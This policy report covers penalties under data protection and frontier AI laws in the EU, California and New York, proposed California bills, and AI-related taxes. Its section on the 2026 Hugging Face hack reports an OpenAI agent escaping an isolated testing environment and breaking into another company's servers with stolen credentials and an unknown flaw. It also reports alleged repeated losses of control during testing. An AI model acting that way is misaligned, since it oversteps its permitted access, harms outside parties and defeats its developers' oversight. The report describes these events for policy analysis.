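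### Fines under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must let people see and delete what it holds about them, and must report a data breach within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and half that for less serious violations.

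Garrett Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, counts 1,279 published data protection fines up to September 2022, totalling €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. In May 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion for handling Europeans' data in the United States.

A company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to the data protection regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, whose regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected almost none of it. The yearly figures are from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

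| Year | Fines imposed in Ireland | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 the Irish regulator's fines had reached about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law does not let the regulator collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and most of the companies have appealed. The regulator says it considers none of the fines uncollectable. In June 2026 the High Court upheld a €530 million fine against TikTok but told the regulator to reconsider an order that would have suspended TikTok's transfers of data to China, according to Stanciuc's *Irish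 court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026).

The companies may therefore pay in the end, but years of delay weaken the deterrent. An AI law could require companies to deposit the money while they appeal, or charge them interest at a commercial rate.

### Apps, investment and privacy after 2018

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most alarming estimate of the GDPR's cost. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed and that the extra cost kept many good ones from being launched. The paper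 estimates that consumers will eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) reply that Google removed many of the missing apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would begin deleting outdated apps, and in 2018 its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always removed old apps from its store, saw no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied equally to its store.

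This reply greatly weakens the figure for apps that disappeared. It weakens the figure for new apps less, although Google had also made its reviews of new apps stricter. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR removed some products, but the figure of a 32% loss is probably too high, because it assumes that the GDPR caused the whole decline in new apps.

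The evidence on investment is stronger because it includes comparisons with other countries. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU, the United States and elsewhere. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021), the number of monthly deals fell by 26% in the EU relative to the United States, and by about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. The effect was largest in the first six months. The data end in April 2019, so the study cannot show whether investment later recovered.

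Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate how many venture deals Europe lost because of data protection rules. Suppose each side has 100 deals a month and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals but now has 18% fewer than America. Jia and colleagues found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes it less likely that such moves explain most of the fall. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) finds that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone. This may matter beyond the money, because lead investors do much of the work of evaluating a young company.

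The GDPR's effects are particularly hard to measure because the regulation limits the data that researchers use to study them. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) found that the page views and revenue that an analytics service recorded from European users fell by 12% at 1,084 companies. Part of the fall came from visitors refusing to be tracked. Johnson's review reports that the real loss may have been as small as 0.5%.

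Some of the gains in privacy can be measured. In the law's second year, European companies stored 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service than they would have if they had followed the American trend, according to research that Johnson cites. The same research estimates that the cost of compliance was equivalent to a 20% tax on data storage. Apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Websites shared data with fewer outside companies, but the number returned to its old level within a few months.

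The value of these gains to people is much less clear. In a survey before the GDPR took effect, Polish students valued four of its rights at €6.50 a month. For 450 million EU residents, that would come to about €35 billion a year, but students in one country may not be typical, and people often overstate what they would pay. Annual surveys of Norwegian students found no increase in their sense of control over their data. The research does not show whether the GDPR's benefits were larger than its costs.

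### AI products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, because the Irish data regulator had raised privacy questions. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' posts. Meta launched a limited version the following March. Apple released its AI features for iPhones about five months later in the EU than in the United States because of an EU competition law.

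These delays were a real drawback, but they were short, and none resulted from the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. They show that a developer can meet a regional rule by serving that region later, without changing the product elsewhere. If developers do this, a European safety rule might protect Europeans from a model's everyday faults but not from a catastrophe that began in another country.

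Measuring how the AI Act affects investment will be at least as hard as it was for the GDPR. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so there is no clearly unaffected group to compare against. Europe had far less AI investment than the United States before the Act, so the gap alone is not evidence of the law's effect. Johnson cites a survey in which AI start-ups reported that the GDPR had led them to create new positions, move resources and delete data. The AI Act may well add similar costs, but a survey of costs cannot show how many companies moved away or never started.

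### Whether rules favour large companies

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $10 million set of tests takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Many of the studies in Johnson's review find that the GDPR harmed smaller companies more. The market for technology that outside suppliers sell to websites also became more concentrated just after the law took effect, because websites that dropped suppliers tended to keep the biggest ones. Rogers's results for medical devices are similar.

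Governments often exempt small companies from regulation, but this can discourage companies just below the size threshold from innovating. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that unusually few companies just below that size innovate. When demand for their exports rises, these companies increase their inventions much less than companies of other sizes do, because growth would bring them under the rules.

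Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from companies above the 50-employee threshold, which also gain less from growing, so a higher threshold would not remove it. The rules reduce only minor improvements, because a company with a major invention expects to grow so far past the threshold that it hardly matters. The GDPR may have the opposite effect, since one German study found that it made innovation less radical. A plausible reason is that legal advice is settled for familiar uses of data but not for new ones.

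For AI, a threshold based on employees or revenue would also exempt some dangerous companies. A small company with a very capable model can cause as much harm as a large one and is more likely to go bankrupt before paying damages. The device study found that the threat of lawsuits improved safety mainly at large companies, so exempting small ones removes regulation where liability is weakest. A threshold based on what the model can do avoids this problem but requires a way to measure capability.

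User fees can reduce the burden on small developers without exempting them. Suppose an AI regulator spends $500 million a year on testing models, and the developers it oversees have a combined revenue of $100 billion. A fee of 0.5% of revenue would cover the testing. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would pay $5 million, and one with $50 billion would pay $250 million. If five developers split the cost equally instead, each would pay $100 million, a tenth of the smaller one's revenue. A proportional fee also avoids sudden jumps like the one that discourages French companies from hiring a fiftieth employee. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, but small companies can usually get their first application free.

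A regulator funded by industry fees can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FDA renegotiates its fees and deadlines with the drug industry every five years, but it deals with hundreds of companies. An AI regulator that got half its budget from one developer would be in a much weaker position. A legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law and guaranteeing the regulator's budget even if a company stopped paying.

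How much rules entrench large companies also depends on how expensive it already is to compete. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, and $20 million of safety tests would hardly deter a developer about to spend billions on computing. The thousands of smaller companies that build products on top of these models are more like the German app developers. Broad rules on every use of AI could harm them as the GDPR harmed some apps, whereas rules for the few most capable models would put most of the cost on companies that can afford it.

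## Penalties in AI law and how they have been used

California's law on frontier AI applies mainly to large developers, which can afford to comply and can easily afford the fines. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a frontier developer's yearly turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, that would be about $2 billion.

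### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's highest fines are for uses of AI that it bans outright, such as some kinds of manipulation and the scoring of people on their social behaviour. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000 for a banned use. National authorities impose most of these fines.

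The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, with some exceptions for free and open-source models, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

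The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses it access to a model or withholds information. If testing reveals a serious danger, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it, which makes it harder for the developer to simply pay the fine and carry on.

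An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as screening job applicants or helping decide who gets a loan, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment did not postpone the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has had that power for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use it. Large fines under the GDPR have spent years in the courts.

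### California's vetoed bill

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law tied its main penalty to the cost of training. Both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August of that year. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing, at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

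A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. This formula would allow a large fine against a start-up with an expensive model and few sales, which a formula based on revenue would not. However, the cost of training may have little to do with what a company gains from a violation, and the maximum fine for a given model would fall as computing got cheaper.

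These fines also applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped its tests without causing any of these would not have faced them.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" but said it needed refinement. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did so in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

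### What SB 53 requires

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the main duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

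California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, and failing to follow the company's own plan.

Under SB 53, a developer decides much of what it can be fined for. Releasing a model that failed a certain test is a violation if the developer promised to delay such models, but may be legal if it promised only to "consider" the result. In Han and colleagues' race game, sanctions for broken promises worked partly because cautious developers would not cooperate with those that promised nothing. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a plan, but does not require the plans to be equally strict.

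ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a law should require reasonable safeguards, forbid the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and let agencies turn the industry's best practices into binding minimum standards. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while regulators still know too little to write good detailed rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and government bodies check the claims. This approach addresses regulators' lack of knowledge well, but only if companies have to report the evidence that matters.

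SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions before becoming law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm. Anthropic supported the bill.

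### New York, Illinois and the size of the fines

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027.

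Illinois has enacted the third state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The last column of the table shows how long a company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would take to earn the amount of each maximum fine.

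| Law | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Start | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Mainly national authorities | Fines from August 2025 | 26 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission | Fines from August 2026 | 11 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 | 8 minutes |
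| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | January 2027 | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Attorney General | Never took effect | 13 hours, then 39 hours, for a $1 billion training run |

A $1 million fine cannot deter a company that cares only about money from a violation worth more than that, even if the company is certain to be caught. Releasing a frontier model early could easily be worth hundreds of times as much, so the fine alone is too small to affect the decision. Several violations could bring several fines, and a company might still obey for fear of bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws.

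A fast-growing company would face a smaller fine relative to its current revenue than the EU's percentages suggest, because they apply to the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue for all of 2025 was four times that, the maximum fine in 2026 for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be about $168 million, which the company now earns in less than a day. A legislature could avoid this by basing fines on the latest quarter's revenue instead.

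### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53's reporting rules did not cover a serious incident in the law's first year. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). But the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

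The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. It includes:

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- a developer losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

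An agent that breaks into another company's servers has plainly escaped control, but a break-in that injures nobody does not fit any of the first three descriptions, and whether it fits the fourth is debatable. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether the hack or any other incident of the past year had to be reported. The amendment that limited reporting to incidents with actual harm may therefore be why the hack did not clearly have to be reported.

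SB 53 was supposed to collect evidence about dangerous models, and a near miss that hurts nobody is some of the most valuable evidence. OpenAI disclosed this one. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary reports, and a company has less reason to volunteer another if the last one led to a lawsuit. Wiener now thinks that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's main penalties covered theft of property and imminent threats to public safety as well as injuries, so they might have applied to the hack, although a court would have had to decide.

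### Enforcement through older laws

California has still acted against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August. His office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

California's suit against OpenAI uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The California Attorney General's office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI ignored signs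 that agents had already escaped, answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, and told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out unfairly, because every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

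California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000. But courts can count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A company can therefore face a larger total penalty under an old law with a small fine than under a new one with a fine 400 times as large, although nobody can know the total in advance.

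The Attorney General also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to change how it operates. Taking back the profit leaves a violator no worse off than if it had obeyed, so it deters only if violators are always caught. A court order requiring changes may matter more, because it could impose specific safeguards and OpenAI could not lawfully pay to ignore it. In effect, a judge would be writing some of the detailed safety rules that SB 53 left out, though they would apply only to OpenAI and would come after the accident.

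Other states have also relied mainly on demands for information and lawsuits. Fifteen demanded an account of the hack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes another California investigation, into sexual images made with xAI's products, and the Attorney General's efforts to build in-house expertise. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the Attorney General's office is still monitoring whether developers comply with SB 53.

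Officials have been willing to act against large AI companies, which is some evidence against the objection that nobody can enforce rules on them. This record does not yet show that the penalties in the new AI laws make developers act more safely.

### Two models taken offline

In June 2026 the US government acted more directly, putting two AI models out of service for 18 days. This was a prohibition, because the developer could not pay to keep the models running. Unlike a corrective tax, it did not require the government to estimate the expected harm.

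Shutting down models can still cost a developer far more than a fine. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in about $3.3 billion in 18 days. If two models brought in a tenth of that and customers did not switch to the company's other products, an 18-day shutdown of both would cost it more than $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum fine. A mistaken shutdown would also harm customers who relied on the models, whereas a mistaken fine mostly moves money from the company to the government.

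The shutdown also weakens the analogy with large banks, which prosecutors hesitate to ruin. A temporary shutdown hurts a developer without destroying it, so the threat of one is more believable than the threat of a ruinous fine. But a shutdown works only while the developer controls every copy of the model.

### AB 1 and evaluators inside companies

On 7 December 2026, Californian legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond SB 53. Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, support both bills. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses both in the commentary *RTFB*, sums up AB 1 as SB 53 with evaluators inside companies and real enforcement.

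AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. It would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before selling it. This matters because the agent that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, as a catastrophic risk.

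A California bill would strengthen penalties and require loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 to be reported to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California could then act as the federal government did in June, using a power already set out in law.

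AB 1 would require developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research to give permanent access to evaluators assigned by the state. Assigning auditors, rather than letting companies choose them, was one of several changes that together made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat trial. Permanent access would also let evaluators see problems that a brief test might miss. The state would still have to find people who understand the most advanced models and do not hope for a job at the company they watch.

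### SB 27 and limits on AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow development directly, using versions of two options that the AI Futures Project proposed in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later explained the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they also list its weaknesses.

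The bill applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with over 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, it would limit the percentage of compute that these developers could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill does not yet give the percentage, but if it were 40%, at least 60% of a developer's compute would have to go to other work, such as serving customers.

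The other limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to develop its successors. If the period were six months, a company that finished a model in June could sell it at once and use it for safety work, but could not use it for frontier AI research until December. Customers would get that model without delay, though they would probably wait longer for the next one. The waiting period is therefore a partial answer to the objection that safety rules delay useful products.

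From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, what their models can do, and how much employees believe AI speeds up their work.

The bill would fine violators up to $1 million a day or a share of their worldwide annual revenue per day, whichever is greater. Only the Attorney General could enforce this, and there are no criminal penalties. The bill leaves the share blank. Because a year has 365 days, any share above about 0.27% would make the maximum daily fine larger than a company's average daily revenue. A company with Anthropic's revenue, about $185 million a day, could easily pay $1 million a day, but at 1% it could owe $680 million a day.

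Detection may be the weaker part. The compute reports don't have to be independently verified until October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin, and Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. A company that broke the limit for all 18 months would owe about $550 million, or three days' revenue, at $1 million a day. At 1% of annual revenue a day, it would owe more than $370 billion, which no court could realistically collect. With earlier audits, a moderate fine would be more effective than either of these.

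Lifland and colleagues worry most about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which are exempt from the bill's waiting period. Training methods are improving so quickly that a small new model may be better at research than a large one from several months ago, and a company could therefore avoid the waiting period by using small models. Start-ups could also do research with the big developers' newest models and pass on the results. The bill's measure of compute is also weak because each developer may choose its own method of counting.

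Their other main concern is time, because they expect AI that can replace top human researchers to arrive in 2027, possibly as early as May. They hope the bill might "quite optimistically" gain a year. Even an April start is ambitious, because a Californian law normally takes effect the following January. To take effect sooner, the bill would need two-thirds of each house to pass it as an urgent measure.

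### Arguments over the two bills

Supporters mainly argue that no company can slow down alone. At the bills' launch, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in models of AI races, and the usual remedy is a rule that applies to every large developer. According to Mowshowitz, some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support the bills, though they do not speak for their employers.

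Critics object that limits on compute are a crude tool. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it limits the share of compute. Such a limit could burden a careful company as much as a reckless one, and it rewards a developer for buying more chips, since the same percentage then allows more research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because the danger seems so close, but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. A reader who expects slower progress has good reason to oppose it.

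The strongest duties apply only to companies spending more than $100 million or $1 billion a year on frontier research, which would give smaller rivals an advantage. Another common objection, that strict rules protect large companies from competition, is therefore unconvincing here.

More seriously, Gan found that restricting companies to older models for research can increase global risk if a rival country keeps racing. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety did better in Gan's modeling, so the bill's little-noticed power to set such minimums may be one of its most useful parts.

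### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress could pre-empt these bills by passing a federal law that overrides state law. In May 2025 its leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Later that year a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through a defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* from the California Attorney General's office.

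In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect as planned. The following spring, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to reverse the policy, according to Senator Chris Murphy's office.

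The latest proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan draft. It would create federal rules and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a day before California's legislature starts its main work on its own bills.

One national rule would spare companies from following 50 different ones and could also cover developers outside California. Bonta replies that Congress has long been deadlocked on data protection and AI, so giving it sole authority could leave no effective rules. The two positions are easier to reconcile if federal law sets a minimum standard and lets states add to it, but the draft would not let states add their own rules on model development.

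The draft as described might block much of AB 1 and SB 27. It would probably have less effect on California's case against OpenAI, because the unfair competition and public nuisance laws in that case apply to every business and do not specifically regulate AI.

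## AI taxes proposed and enacted

Most proposals to tax AI aim to protect jobs, hold down power bills or reduce inequality, and few have much to do with catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from Vanderbilt University, lists ten possible taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general reforms, such as a higher corporate income tax. The taxes' stated goals include making companies pay their fair share, discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies.

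Faivre and Cen suggest sorting such taxes by what they apply to. A tax is better at changing what companies do the closer it is to the harmful activity, and better suited to sharing gains or paying for public services the closer it is to profits or revenue.

| What is taxed | Leading example | Main purpose | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Virginia's tax, in force since July 2026 | State revenue | Slight, because safe and dangerous models both use power |
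| Chips | Equipment taxes, tariffs and export fees | Revenue | Uncertain |
| Data | Charges on training data | Paying creators | Almost none |
| Tokens or revenue | A House bill, in committee | A jobs programme | Slight, and only after release |
| Profit | Taxes on unusually high profits | Sharing gains | Slight |
| Company shares | A Senate bill, in committee | Public payments and control | Depends on how officials vote the shares |

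A chip tax could be easy to collect, because few companies sell advanced AI chips. It would raise the cost of training a dangerous model, but also the cost of safety research. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, scarcer compute reduces the risk only when many companies are racing.

Taxes on data mostly concern writers and artists whose work developers use without paying. Faivre and Cen mention a charge based on the number of non-synthetic training samples, which would encourage developers to train on AI-generated text instead. They also show that a tax credit for the total amount paid to creators would favour a few large licensing deals, while a credit for the number of creators paid would favour many tiny payments.

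### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, including for electricity they generate themselves. It applies whether or not they run AI. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly would owe about $9.6 million a year.

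The state keeps at most $600 million a year, which it would collect once data centres used about 55 billion kWh. It returns anything above that, minus administrative costs, in proportion to the tax each operator paid. If an operator uses q of the industry's total consumption Q, its final bill above the cap is roughly

$600 million × q/Q.

If total consumption rose to 80 billion kWh, Virginia would collect $880 million and return about $280 million, so the average rate after refunds would fall to 0.75 cents per kWh. Further growth would not increase the industry's total tax bill. The largest refunds go to the operators that use the most electricity. Sweden also refunded its nitrogen oxide charge, but in proportion to the energy each plant produced, which rewarded cleaner plants.

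Governor Abigail Spanberger said the budget compromise would make the industry pay its fair share and keep it from driving up families' costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). But the revenue goes into the general budget, and the tax provision reserves none of it for household bills. Ohio's utility regulator has dealt with bills more directly. It requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less, so that other customers are less likely to pay for unused equipment.

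Virginia's tax rate is too low to influence decisions about dangerous models. If a large training run used 300 million kWh, the tax would add $3.3 million to a project that might cost hundreds of millions.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Virginia still gives data centres more in tax relief than it collects from them. It exempts their equipment from sales tax, which costs the state more than $1.5 billion a year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*. Some legislators wanted to repeal the exemption before it expires in 2035. Others feared that repeal would damage the state's reputation with investors, and the electricity tax was the compromise. The law firm Williams Mullen (2026) reports that Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June.

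The federal government also favours investment in AI, partly through bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $10 billion on servers saves $2.1 billion in tax immediately, at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. If it had to deduct a fifth of the cost each year, it would save $420 million a year for five years, worth about $1.8 billion today at an annual discount rate of 8%. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $290 million more, and removing it would be like putting a 3% tax on the servers. South Korea cut its credit by less than that, and investment there still fell.

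Supporters of bonus depreciation can reply that companies also deduct wages immediately, so the rule treats machines like workers. Removing bonus depreciation only for AI would put servers at a disadvantage to other equipment. Payroll tax creates a larger difference between workers and machines, because employers pay it on wages but not on computers.

Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of this was for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, so they would not yet owe a tax on profits.

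Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres and require operators to report their electricity and water use. Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would help workers adapt to AI, using money tied to AI infrastructure rather than AI use.

### Federal taxes on data centres

The *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, would remove tax breaks and tax data centre operators at a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. A company that uses its own data centre has no rental income to tax, so for the largest companies the government would use the centre's costs to estimate its minimum receipts. For all but the largest companies, equipment installed before 2024 would reduce the tax. Wyden's priority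 for the revenue is helping people whom AI harms economically.

The staff argue that the tax would not stop the construction boom, because the largest cloud companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres this year. If they are right, the tax would also do little to slow a race between developers.

Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would impose a federal tax of 1 cent per kWh on the electricity data centres use. Techstrong IT reports that Salinas's office expects the tax to raise about $1.76 billion a year. That implies data centres use about 176 billion kWh a year. A one-gigawatt site running constantly would owe about $88 million a year. The bill has been in committee since August, according to the tracking site LegiScan.

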